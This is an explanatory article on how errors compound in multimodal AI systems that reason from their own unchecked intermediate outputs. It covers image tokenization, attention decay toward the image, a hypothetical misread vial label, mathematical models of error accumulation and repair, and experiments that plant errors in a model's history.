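# Error propagation in multimodal AI systems that reason from their own unchecked outputs

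## How a multimodal system comes to reason from its own output

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of data, such as images and text, and may also produce more than one kind. It rarely answers a hard question about a picture in one step. It first describes the picture, does some arithmetic, and perhaps enlarges a corner. Anything it produces before the answer and then reads back is an *intermediate output*. An intermediate output is *unverified* if nothing has checked it against the original input or another source independent of the step that produced it.

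*Error propagation* occurs when a mistake in one step makes a later step or the final answer wrong. Any calculation done in stages carries this risk. Multimodal systems differ in that one model often interprets the input, reasons from that interpretation, and writes the explanation people use to judge the result.

Developers also train new models partly on text and images that older models produced, so errors can pass from one generation to the next in a similar but slower loop. The loop discussed here occurs within a single task, where the model stays the same and only its input grows.

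### From picture to tokens, from tokens to words

A language model works on *tokens*: short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, each of which the model represents as a list of numbers, a vector. A picture has to take the same form before the model can use it. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that combine vision and language, describes the usual route. An encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels each, turns every patch into a vector, and adds a code for the patch's position. A neural network then lets each patch's vector absorb information from all the others. The result is a sequence of visual tokens, which a small connecting module converts to the format of the language model. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), these vectors simply join the text in the model's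 *context*, the body of material it can draw on while it writes. (Some other designs keep the visual tokens apart and give the language model extra layers for consulting them.)

An image can lose detail at this stage, before any reasoning starts. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for the company's Claude models, one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Larger pictures are shrunk first. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 2,576 by 1,449 on recent models and to 1,456 by 819 on the rest, and *Vision* warns that resizing can make text less legible. A decimal point six pixels wide would shrink to about four pixels on recent models and about two on the rest. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a very large image that comes to 35,344 patches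 at original detail and 2,500 after resizing. The "original input" available to later steps is therefore often a reduced copy.

The model then writes its response one token at a time. At each point, as Vo sets out, it works from a probability for every possible next token:

$$\Pr(w_k \mid \text{image},\, w_{<k})$$

where $w_k$ is the token about to be written and $w_{<k}$ is all the text before it. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of the whole response. Each new token depends on the image and on all the text before it, including the text the model has just written. Nothing in the formula marks an earlier token as true or false. A wrong figure enters the condition for the next token in the same way as a right one, and in ordinary generation it stays there: the model can write a correction further down, but it cannot erase.

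A *chain of thought* is the series of written reasoning steps that a model produces before its answer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey of the technique in multimodal models, formalise it as a sum over possible chains. For a chain of just two steps, $s_1$ and $s_2$, their formula comes to

$$\Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) = \sum_{s_1,\, s_2} \Pr(s_1 \mid \text{input})\; \Pr(s_2 \mid s_1, \text{input})\; \Pr(\text{answer} \mid s_2)$$

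This is a simplification, since a real model can look back at every earlier step and not just the latest, but it shows that the input affects the answer only through the steps. The sum covers all the chains the model might have written, but in an actual run the model writes only one, and the answer depends on that chain.

The evidence suggests that the model goes back to the image less and less as it reasons, although nothing described so far prevents it from doing so at every step. For each new token, an attention mechanism distributes weights that add up to one over everything in the context. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that the image's total share therefore tends to shrink as the context grows, unless the model concentrates ever more sharply on it. If the weights were even, a 1,296-token image with a 200-token question would start with 87%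 of the attention and have 24% after 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, measured attention in eight openly available models of 2 to 38 billion parameters. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own earlier text kept rising. Because attention weights show only imperfectly what drives an output, the researchers also deleted all the visual tokens partway through the response. Deletions that removed up to 59% of the prompt reduced accuracy very little. *Remember-R1* (2026) calls the drift away from the image "visual forgetting".

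The deletion result probably has a benign explanation for most questions, which is that the text already held what the model needed from the image by the time the image was deleted. But the rest of the answer then depends on the text, so if the model misreads the image in the first few dozen tokens, later steps work from that misreading. The larger of the eight models gave the image more weight at its maximum, and the pattern may be weaker in the strongest commercial systems, which were not tested.

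### What the system reads back

A later step can use the evidence to correct a misreading only if that evidence is still available. Kinds of intermediate output differ a good deal in how much evidence they leave available.

| Intermediate output | Example | Is the original input still available to later steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Description or transcription | The text of a receipt, copied out | Yes, if one model does everything; no, if a second model receives only the text |
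| Reasoning step | A subtotal, an inference | Yes, while the model is writing the same answer |
| Crop or annotation | An enlarged corner of a chart; a box around an object | Usually, because the full image stays in the context |
| Generated image | The same room, redrawn from another angle | Usually, beside the generated image |
| Dialogue history | The model's answers to earlier questions | Yes, until the application clears or condenses the history |
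| Summary | One page in place of the first fifty exchanges | No, unless the application keeps the input and supplies it again |
| Saved note | "The boiler is a 2019 model", from a photograph | Only if the system stored the photograph or a link to it |

Crops are the safest item in the table, since their pixels come from the input. OpenAI built cropping, zooming and rotating into the chain of thought of its o3 and o4-mini models, now superseded. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) acknowledged that a model can misread the result even when the tool steps are correct, and this limit still applies in principle. An annotation is riskier than a plain crop because a misplaced box is a mistaken claim about the image, and later steps treat it as part of the image.

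Generated images can introduce things that were never in the input. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studies "helper" images, which are made during reasoning to help answer a question. The model first writes a one- or two-sentence request for a helpful picture, an image generator draws it, and the model then answers with both the original and the helper image in its context. In a modular pipeline, the generator is a separate system. A *unified model* both interprets and generates images, so it does all three steps itself. In one of the paper's examples, the question is about a small blue stool, but the helper image shows a large white one in its place. The original image, still in context, contradicts the helper, but whether models benefit from this has to be tested.

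During a long task, a multimodal system can lose its original input. Anthropic states that Claude has access to every image from earlier turns of a conversation, but a conversation can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of material a model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes one remedy, compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. The application can choose to keep recent turns word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier version of the documentation, states that the service drops all message blocks before the summary, so any image in them is lost too. OpenAI offers a similar service and describes the condensed item it carries forward as opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a person cannot read or check that intermediate output.

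Applications can also delete selected parts of the context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes removing reasoning from earlier turns and old tool results, including screenshots. A conclusion can therefore remain in the context after the image and reasoning behind it have been deleted.

Of the outputs a multimodal system reasons from, saved notes last the longest. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in multimodal agents, distinguishes context, which is what the model has before it now, from memory, which determines what is kept and when it is retrieved. Many systems store a caption or a structured record of an image, and some, including a memory system for screenshots called MIRIX, then discard the image. The survey objects that retrieval cannot recover what the caption left out, and that a caption may also add an interpretation the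 image never supported. *Learning to Remember* (2026) raises much the same design question, which is whether the memory keeps enough of the source to verify and correct an answer later.

*MemEye* (2026) measured the loss by comparing memory methods that replace every image with a dense caption against methods that work from the images. The captions did about as well on questions about the general scene. On questions that needed one stored pixel-level detail, such as a colour, a texture or small print (which can include a decimal point), the best caption-based method scored 0.39 out of 1 and the best image-based methods scored 0.64.

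### A misread label

Suppose that a nurse photographs a vial and asks an assistant what volume contains a 50 mg dose. The concentration on the label is 2.5 mg/mL. The case is hypothetical, and the system writes:

1. The label gives a concentration of 25 mg/mL.
2. Volume equals dose divided by concentration.
3. 50 mg ÷ 25 mg/mL = 2 mL.
4. Draw up 2 mL.

The right volume is 50 ÷ 2.5 = 20 mL. Two millilitres of the actual liquid contain 2 × 2.5 = 5 mg, a tenth of the dose. Yet the formula and the division are right, the units cancel, and the instruction follows from the division, so every step after the first is correct given the step before it.

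The mistake in step 1 is a *local error*, specifically a *perception error*, which means that the system misread the input rather than drawing a faulty inference from a correct reading. *ThinkWise* (2026), which classifies the failures of multimodal models, makes this distinction, and *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning chains, explicitly counts misread symbols as perception errors. If the system had correctly read 2.5 but then multiplied instead of dividing, the error would have had nothing to do with the picture.

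When the wrong concentration makes the volume wrong, the error has propagated. It becomes an *error cascade* if it leads to several later errors. If each vial holds 10 mL, for example, the system asks for one vial when the dose needs two. It then saves a note that the patient received 50 mg, when the real dose was 5 mg. The next day it reads the note, sees that the patient has not improved, and concludes that 50 mg is too little and the patient needs 100 mg. If somebody reads the label correctly this time, the dose rises twentyfold, although it only doubles in the record. Researchers call it *hallucination snowballing* when a model bases further false statements on an earlier false one. In *self-conditioning*, a model's own earlier errors in its context make it more likely to err again, even where the new mistake does not follow from the old.

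Several errors in one answer form a cascade only if one causes another. *HopChain* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a model that had to count the dots on five ladybirds. It counted four dots where there were three, six where there were five, and seven where there were six, then added its figures correctly and answered 22 instead of 19. All three perception errors propagated into the sum, but none caused another.

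Errors do not always propagate. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, includes a case in which two variants of the same model misread an engineering diagram at the start. One variant recovered, while the other carried the misreading through an entire, internally coherent derivation. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) describes a system with a perception stage, which reports the direction of a target, and a reasoning stage that works from those reports. When an obstruction spoiled one report, the reasoning stage detected a conflict with the earlier spatial context and overrode the report. However, it accepted a wrong direction that the perception stage repeated frame after frame. Recovery seems to require something in the context that contradicts the error, which the text in the vial example lacks.

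The first risk is to reliability, because the answer is wrong, here by a factor of ten. The second is to interpretability, people's ability to understand and check how a system reached its answer. A reviewer who sees only the four written steps finds sound pharmacy arithmetic. The reviewer cannot tell from the text that the steps lack *grounding*, the degree to which the original input supports a statement. This is true even if the reasoning has perfect *faithfulness*, meaning that the visible steps reflect what really produced the answer, as the step dividing 50 by 25 does here.

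Adding a check does not necessarily help. If the system checks its answer by multiplying back, 2 mL × 25 mg/mL gives 50 mg, so the check passes a wrong volume. This error is called a *false acceptance*. If a second model looks at the same shrunken photograph, it may miss the same decimal point. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several components or checks fail together for the same reason. A person could spot the fault in seconds by comparing the text with the full-size photograph, but someone who saw only the text would have no reason to stop unless they happened to know the product's strength.

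## Theory: how errors add up over a chain of steps

In the vial example, one misread decimal point made the answer wrong even though every other step was correct. How often this happens in long tasks depends on how often single steps go wrong, whether one mistake makes the next more likely, and whether the system recovers. Most of the theory is about language models that write text, but the same arithmetic applies when a step is a caption, a crop or a reading from a chart.

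### The simplest model

Suppose that each step is right with probability $p$ regardless of what came before, and that no later step repairs a wrong one. The chance that a chain of $n$ steps contains no error is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Setting $p^n$ equal to a target success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the system completes at that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

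| Accuracy per step | Success after 50 steps | Success after 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 13% | 34 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, gave the pessimistic reading of this formula in 2023. His slides for a public lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), define $e$ as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Training can reduce $e$, but as long as $e$ stays above zero, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong.

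*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. When $p$ is close to 1, the length at 50% success is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 takes the system from 34 steps to 69, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the length by ten. A benchmark made of short questions would barely register either gain, because each adds a percentage point of accuracy or less. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can look as if it is levelling off while the tasks a model can finish keep getting longer. Their conclusion is mathematically compatible with LeCun's, since he holds the error rate fixed and lengthens the task, while they hold the success rate fixed and lower the error rate.

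A 50% success rate is a low standard for any important task. For any per-step accuracy $p$, a chain with a 99% chance of success can be only about 1/69 as long as one with a 50% chance, because $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$. A system that is 99.9% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but for a 99% chance the chain can be only ten steps long.

The forecast also depends heavily on what counts as a step. LeCun counts tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with one error per thousand tokens, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 700 tokens, or roughly every page. For a 10,000-token answer to have an even chance of being correct, the error rate would have to be about 7 per 100,000 tokens. Models produce correct work of that length, so either the rate is already very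 low or the formula describes them badly. Miranda thinks the second explanation is worth testing and notes that the formula assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them.

### Error rates are not uniform

Some tokens are much easier to get right than others. After "Draw up 2", the "mL" is nearly certain, while the "2" depends on a reading and a calculation. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this difference into a two-rate model. They call a token *key* if its correctness depends on distant context or outside knowledge, as with a factual claim or a logical connective. Local grammar and the surrounding text largely settle the rest. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, then

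$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate on key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ is the much lower rate on ordinary ones. Arbuzov and colleagues expect $e_{\text{non}}$ to approach zero as context builds up. For the size of $k$ they rely on earlier measurements in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. A model's accuracy in predicting those tokens also tracked its performance on downstream tasks closely, while its accuracy on the other 91% hardly tracked it at all.

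If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are never wrong, the chance that the answer is correct is $0.99^{90}$, or about 40%. With a 1% error rate on all 1,000 tokens, it would be $0.99^{1000}$, or 0.004%. For longer answers, the chance depends entirely on how the number of key tokens grows with length. The table extends the example to 4,000 tokens.

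| Growth in key tokens beyond 1,000 tokens | Key tokens in 4,000 | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 360 | 3% |
| With the square root of length | 180 | 16% |
| With the logarithm of length | 108 | 34% |
| None | 90 | 40% |

If key tokens keep a constant 9% share, the decay is still exponential, only slower. The gentler rows depend on the hypothesis that $k$ grows more slowly than the text. In support, Arbuzov and colleagues argue that even a book-length argument depends on a bounded number of critical decisions, and they cite a method that compressed context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the curves are theoretical rather than fitted to data.

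The more useful lesson for multimodal systems is probably to improve the weakest step first. Suppose that a system reads labels correctly 90% of the time and gets each of three later steps right 99.9% of the time. It succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.999^3$, or 89.7%, of cases. Making the later steps perfect would raise this to 90.0%, while halving the misreadings would raise it to 94.7%. Any chain with one weak step behaves this way. Arbuzov and colleagues also describe how, after a mistake on a key token, the later text reads fluently and stays consistent with the mistake, as the nurse's four steps did.

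Error rates can also rise along the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve language models puzzles in which the model reorders a list by swapping neighbouring items and has to keep track of the list in writing. They model the error rate at step $d$ as a baseline plus a term that grows with $d$. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, the fitted rate is $0.02 + 0.001d$. The chance of $m$ steps without an error is then at most

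$$\exp\!\left(-0.02\,m - 0.001\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

The formula predicts 50% accuracy at about 22 steps and 10% at 50 steps, where a constant 2% error rate would leave 36%. GPT-4o's measured accuracy was close to the formula's predictions, at 78% on puzzles that need ten moves and 34% on those that need thirty. This match is weak evidence for the formula because the researchers fitted the curve to the same data, but a statistical test did reject a constant error rate. Across the twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% between 19 and 31 moves. Newer models would presumably stay accurate for more moves. The puzzles are also unforgiving, since one misplaced item makes the whole state wrong.

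So assuming a uniform error rate overstates the risk from tokens that hardly matter and understates the risk late in a long task that requires tracking details exactly.

### One error makes another more likely

Guo, Wu and Yiu used the same puzzles to measure directly how the error rate at each written step depended on whether the previous step contained an error. The rate was 0.031 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.034) after a correct step and 0.089 (0.082 to 0.096) after an erroneous one, nearly three times as high.

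A tripling sounds alarming, but its effect on the average is small. Let $x$ be the long-run share of steps that contain an error. If only the preceding step matters, an error follows a correct step with probability 0.031 and another error with probability 0.089, so

$$x = 0.031\,(1-x) + 0.089\,x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.031}{1 - 0.089 + 0.031} \approx 0.033$$

Errors are rare to begin with, so the higher rate seldom applies, and the average rises only from 3.1% to 3.3%.

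Nor does this kind of dependence break the product formula. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, write the chance of an error-free chain as

$$P(\text{no error}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that step $k$ is right *given that every earlier step was right*. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any chain, dependent or not. Whatever happens after an error plays no part in it. With the measured rates, the chance of 50 error-free steps is $0.969^{50}$, or 21%, and the figure of 0.089 never enters. If the same number of errors fell independently, the chance would be slightly lower, at 19%, because clustered errors leave more runs untouched. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports.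 It turns out to be a dispensable one, provided that $p$ stands for accuracy after a clean history.

The 3.3% rate evidently counts only new mistakes. If it also counted steps that carried a wrong list forward without adding a new error, a rate of 0.089 after an error would mean that models corrected 91% of their errors at the next step. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o solving only 7% of puzzles longer than 50 moves. By this count, the nurse's assistant made one error in four steps, even though the four steps together led to the wrong dose.

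Hard puzzles and late steps produce more errors of every kind, which alone would make errors cluster, so the measurement does not show that the earlier error caused the later one. Experiments that plant errors in a model's context can distinguish between the two explanations, and Sinha and colleagues used one to demonstrate self-conditioning.

The reassuring average also assumes that the risk of error at each step depends only on the step before. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, consider a worse case in which every past error stays in the context and adds to the risk of new ones. They approximate the error rate at step $t$ as $\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the rate with a clean history and $c$ is how strongly past errors raise the risk. With $\bar q = 0.02$ and $c = 0.05$, the rate reaches 22% by step 50. They have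 not fitted $c$ to any data, so this example shows only how much the error rate could depend on $c$.

### Repair changes the long run

The most important assumption is that errors are never repaired. Commenters challenged it soon after LeCun published the argument. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong forum post, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong estimate and later correct it. The probability of a wrong answer then rises and falls again as the text grows, whereas under $(1-e)^n$ it can only rise. The dispute is partly about definitions. If an answer that contains a mistake and its correction still counts as correct, the mistake never took the model outside LeCun's set of correct answers, and $e$ is much smaller than the rate at which models make mistakes.

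Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back. Let $a$ be the probability that a correct state becomes wrong at the next step, and $r$ the probability that a wrong state becomes correct. If $c_n$ is the chance of being correct after $n$ steps, then

$$c_{n+1} = (1-a)\,c_n + r\,(1-c_n)$$

and $c_n$ settles at the value where the two flows balance:

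$$c_\infty = \frac{r}{a+r}$$

For an error rate of 0.02 and a repair rate of 0.2 (figures chosen for illustration), the long-run chance of being correct is $0.2/0.22$, or about 91%. The chain settles near this level within about twenty steps and stays there however long the task is. Without repair, the chance would be $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, after 50 steps and would keep falling. An error in this example lasts five steps on average, so even fairly slow repair prevents the exponential decay toward zero.

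The 91% is the chance that the system is correct at a given moment, while the chance that it was correct throughout is still 36%. For an essay, only the final state matters, but a system that acts or saves notes as it goes may cause harm before it corrects an error. If the nurse's assistant had noticed its misreading after the note was in the record, the correction would not by itself have changed the note.

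A single repair rate is also too simple for a multimodal system. An arithmetic slip can be found by redoing the sum, and everything needed for that is in the text. A misread label can be found only by looking at the label again, and by then the system may have deleted the image or reduced it to a caption. Suppose that the 2% error rate consists of 1.8% slips, which the system repairs at a rate of 0.2, and 0.2% misreadings, which it can never repair. The chance of being correct after $n$ steps is then approximately

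$$0.998^n \times \frac{0.2}{0.218}$$

That gives 83% after 50 steps and 34% after 500. The decay is exponential again, and the irreparable errors alone set its rate, although they were only a tenth of the total. In long tasks, keeping the evidence available may therefore improve reliability more than reducing repairable errors.

Miranda proposes fitting both models to success rates at different chain lengths, using systems with a strict checker that lets them go back and retry, but reports no results yet. Real repair rates surely vary with the task and the kind of error.

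### Unfamiliar states of the learner's own making

An older reason to expect repair to be difficult comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. The recordings cover only situations the expert got into, so once the learner makes a mistake, it may face a situation where it has no example to follow. A car trained on recordings of careful drivers, for instance, has few examples of steering back from the verge.

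Ross and Bagnell worked out the cost in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the reasoning. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, and $H$ the number of steps. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner is lost from then on, it loses that step and all the remaining ones, $H-t+1$ in total. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

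$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}\,(H-t+1) \;\lesssim\; \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the learner loses 4.9 steps on average. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the loss would be 0.1 steps. Over 200 steps the loss is 18.8, nearly four times as much for twice the length. The loss grows with the square of the length only because the learner cannot recover after a mistake.

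Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid this worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) considers learners that know how their environment responds to each action, and describes a condition under which the loss would grow only in proportion to length. For a language model, the environment's response is known, since each token the model writes is added to the text. But the bound also grows with the number of possible states, and every distinct text is a state, so it guarantees little in practice.

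The corresponding idea for language models is *exposure bias*. In basic training, a model predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote, but in use it predicts the next token of text that it has partly written itself, including its own mistakes. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, Samy Bengio and colleagues formalised the problem in 2015. Exposure bias gives LeCun's argument a mechanism that the formula alone lacks. If the training text contains few examples of recovery from a given kind of error, the model has little basis for recovering from it.

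How well a model recovers from its own mistakes should depend on its training data. One participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that the internet is full of small grammatical errors followed by good text, so a model can learn to carry on correctly after them. The same participant expected more trouble where people do their thinking in private and publish only the finished result, as in scientific papers. Image captions probably present the same problem, because few of them begin with a misreading and then correct it. Developers now also train models on their own attempts through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. This exposes a model to its own mistakes and should help it recover from them, but only from those the reward can detect.

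### Keeping only results that pass a check

A system can also check each result before building on it, rather than rely on spontaneous repair. Starting over until a whole run succeeds takes many more steps when the task is long. At 98% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds 13% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one correct run takes 22 complete runs, or 2,200 steps, and somebody still has to recognise which run is correct. With a perfect check after every step, the task would take about 102 steps.

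In their main theorem, Liu and colleagues establish how much an imperfect check can guarantee. The system works through $N$ steps, generating a candidate result at each one and checking it. If the check accepts the candidate, the system keeps it and moves on. If not, it tries again from the last accepted result, up to $R$ attempts, and abandons the whole task if the check rejects them all.

Two probabilities describe a step that starts from correct results. The rejection rate $\rho$ is the chance that the check rejects a given candidate, right or wrong. The accepted error rate $\alpha$ is the share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance that the check rejects all $R$ candidates is $\rho^R$, so the step yields an accepted result with probability $1-\rho^R$, and that result is right with probability $1-\alpha$. Multiplying along the chain gives

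$$P(\text{all } N \text{ steps accepted and correct}) \;\ge\; \left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N$$

It is an inequality because $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are upper limits, and many steps may fall below them. The multiplication again uses the chain rule, so the steps need not be independent.

More attempts shrink $\rho^R$ but leave $\alpha$ alone. To see why, let $w$ be the chance that a single attempt produces a wrong result and the check accepts it. The system keeps a wrong result on attempt $i$ if the check rejected the previous $i-1$ candidates and then accepts a wrong one, which has probability $\rho^{i-1}w$. Adding these up over $R$ attempts and dividing by the chance that the system keeps anything at all gives

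$$\alpha = \frac{w\,(1-\rho^R)/(1-\rho)}{1-\rho^R} = \frac{w}{1-\rho}$$

and $R$ has cancelled out. A retry gives the system another chance to produce a right answer and an equal chance to produce a wrong one that gets through. The proportion of wrong results among those accepted is the same on the twelfth attempt as on the first.

Liu and colleagues work a hypothetical case with 100 steps, up to 12 attempts per step, a rejection rate of 1/2 and an accepted error rate of 0.0002. The chance of twelve rejections in a row is $0.5^{12} \approx 0.00024$, so

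$$\left[(1-0.00024)(1-0.0002)\right]^{100} \approx 0.956$$

The system allows up to 1,200 attempts but uses fewer than 200 on average, because half of all candidates pass. Unlimited attempts would raise the guarantee to at most $0.9998^{100}$, or 98%. If 1% of accepted results were wrong, this limit would fall to $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Both limits follow the formula $p^n$, where $p$ is now the accuracy of accepted results rather than of raw steps.

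Longer chains require a lower error rate per step. To guarantee 95% reliability over 100 steps, at most about 1 in 1,950 accepted results may be wrong. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is about 1 in 19,500.

The value of $\alpha$ depends on both the checker and how many wrong results the model produces, so it can differ greatly from the chance that a wrong result passes the check, which is the usual way to describe a checker. Suppose the check passes every right result. If half of the candidates are right, the check must catch all but 2 in 10,000 of the wrong ones to reach an $\alpha$ of 0.0002. If 98% are right, it only has to catch 99% of the wrong ones. A weak model therefore needs a far better checker than a strong one to reach the same reliability.

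A stricter check can lower $\alpha$, but it also rejects more candidates. Suppose that half of the candidates are right, and that a check passes 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. One such check leaves $\alpha$ at 10%. Requiring four independent checks to agree lowers it to about 0.015%, but raises the rejection rate from 50% to 67%, so the system needs 21 attempts instead of 12 to keep the same risk of running out. These figures assume that the checks are independent. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, they pass the same wrong results, and adding more of them may gain nothing.

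The theorem's conditions are demanding for a system that works from images:

- Repeated attempts at a step have to be independent draws from the same distribution. A model that reads the same shrunken photograph twelve times may misread it the same way each time. The theorem also excludes retries that use feedback from the rejection, although feedback might help in practice.
- The limits on $\rho$ and $\alpha$ have to hold at every correct state the system can reach, and a good average is not enough. If one label is illegible at the available resolution, every accepted reading of that label may be wrong.
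- The check has to cover everything the system carries forward. A system that verifies a number but also keeps the paragraph of reasoning behind it has let unchecked material through.
- The task has to divide into steps that a check can accept or reject, and correct steps have to lead to a correct answer. The system also has to stop when its attempts run out, without falling back on its best rejected candidate.

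The multiplying-back check in the vial example passes a wrong reading as readily as a right one. For misreadings, $\alpha$ is therefore no better than the model's raw error rate, and the guarantee is no stronger than it would be without a check. However, the theorem doesn't account for a system repairing an error it has already accepted, so a real system may do better than the bound.

Liu and colleagues state that the paper's experiments do not test the theorem directly. Their main test pairs two unrelated mathematics problems, so an error in the first need not affect the second, and their procedure carries several candidates forward and uses fallbacks where the theorem requires the system to stop. The arithmetic experiments show how much the value of retries varies. On three-digit addition in base 7, a small DeepSeek model got 8% of problems right at the first attempt and 98% right at least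 once in 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the same model produced no right answer in 32 attempts, so even a perfect checker would have had no right answer to accept.

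## Experiments that plant an error in the text a model reads back

An experimenter can test whether one mistake causes the next by writing the first mistake into the model's history. The model gets the same task twice, once with a correct history and once with a history that differs only by a chosen error. If the later answers are worse in the second case, the planted error is the cause.

Records of ordinary runs can't establish whether earlier errors in a model's context cause its later ones. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures on three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that about 20% of those on GAIA (general research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. One WebShop agent got stuck in an endless loop, rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The failed searches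 in its context may have made it search badly again, but the record is also consistent with an agent that was simply bad at searching.

The weakness of planting errors is that they may differ from the errors a model makes itself. Unlike the model's own mistakes, a planted one may be text the model was very unlikely to write, which could make it easier to catch. But an experimenter who looks for plausible errors may choose ones that are unusually hard to catch. In a check reported in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small text model followed a wrong answer about as readily after its own reasoning steps as after someone else's. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers planted the wrong answer in both cases.

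Planted errors do not always propagate. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a wrong reasoning step led to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases. In the rest, the model corrected the step or reached the right answer despite it. These experiments measure what happens after an error, not how often errors occur, so a large effect may come from a rare error.

### Wrong totals in a running sum

For their main test of self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues chose a task with steps so easy that only its length should cause errors. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn the user names one word, and the model replies with only the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the replies should be 88 and then 57. Models look up numbers and add two numbers almost perfectly when each is a separate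 task. Yet by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven smaller open models in the test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 57 but the model wrote 67, and the next word is worth 10, then 77 counts as correct. The score therefore excludes inherited errors, and a drop in it means the model is making new mistakes.

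Accuracy per turn fell as the dialogues grew longer, which might have been due to length alone. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was below its starting value, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, although the number of turns stayed the same, and this additional decline is called self-conditioning.

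Larger models handled long histories well, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the number of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of its context, which is also how it picks up a task from a few examples in a prompt. After a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and a larger model may be better at predicting it.

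The researchers kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. But trimming the history suits this task unusually well, since the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. Trimming also cannot repair a total that is already wrong, because the model no longer has the earlier words it would need to recompute the sum. In a task about a picture, the system would at least have to keep the picture in context.

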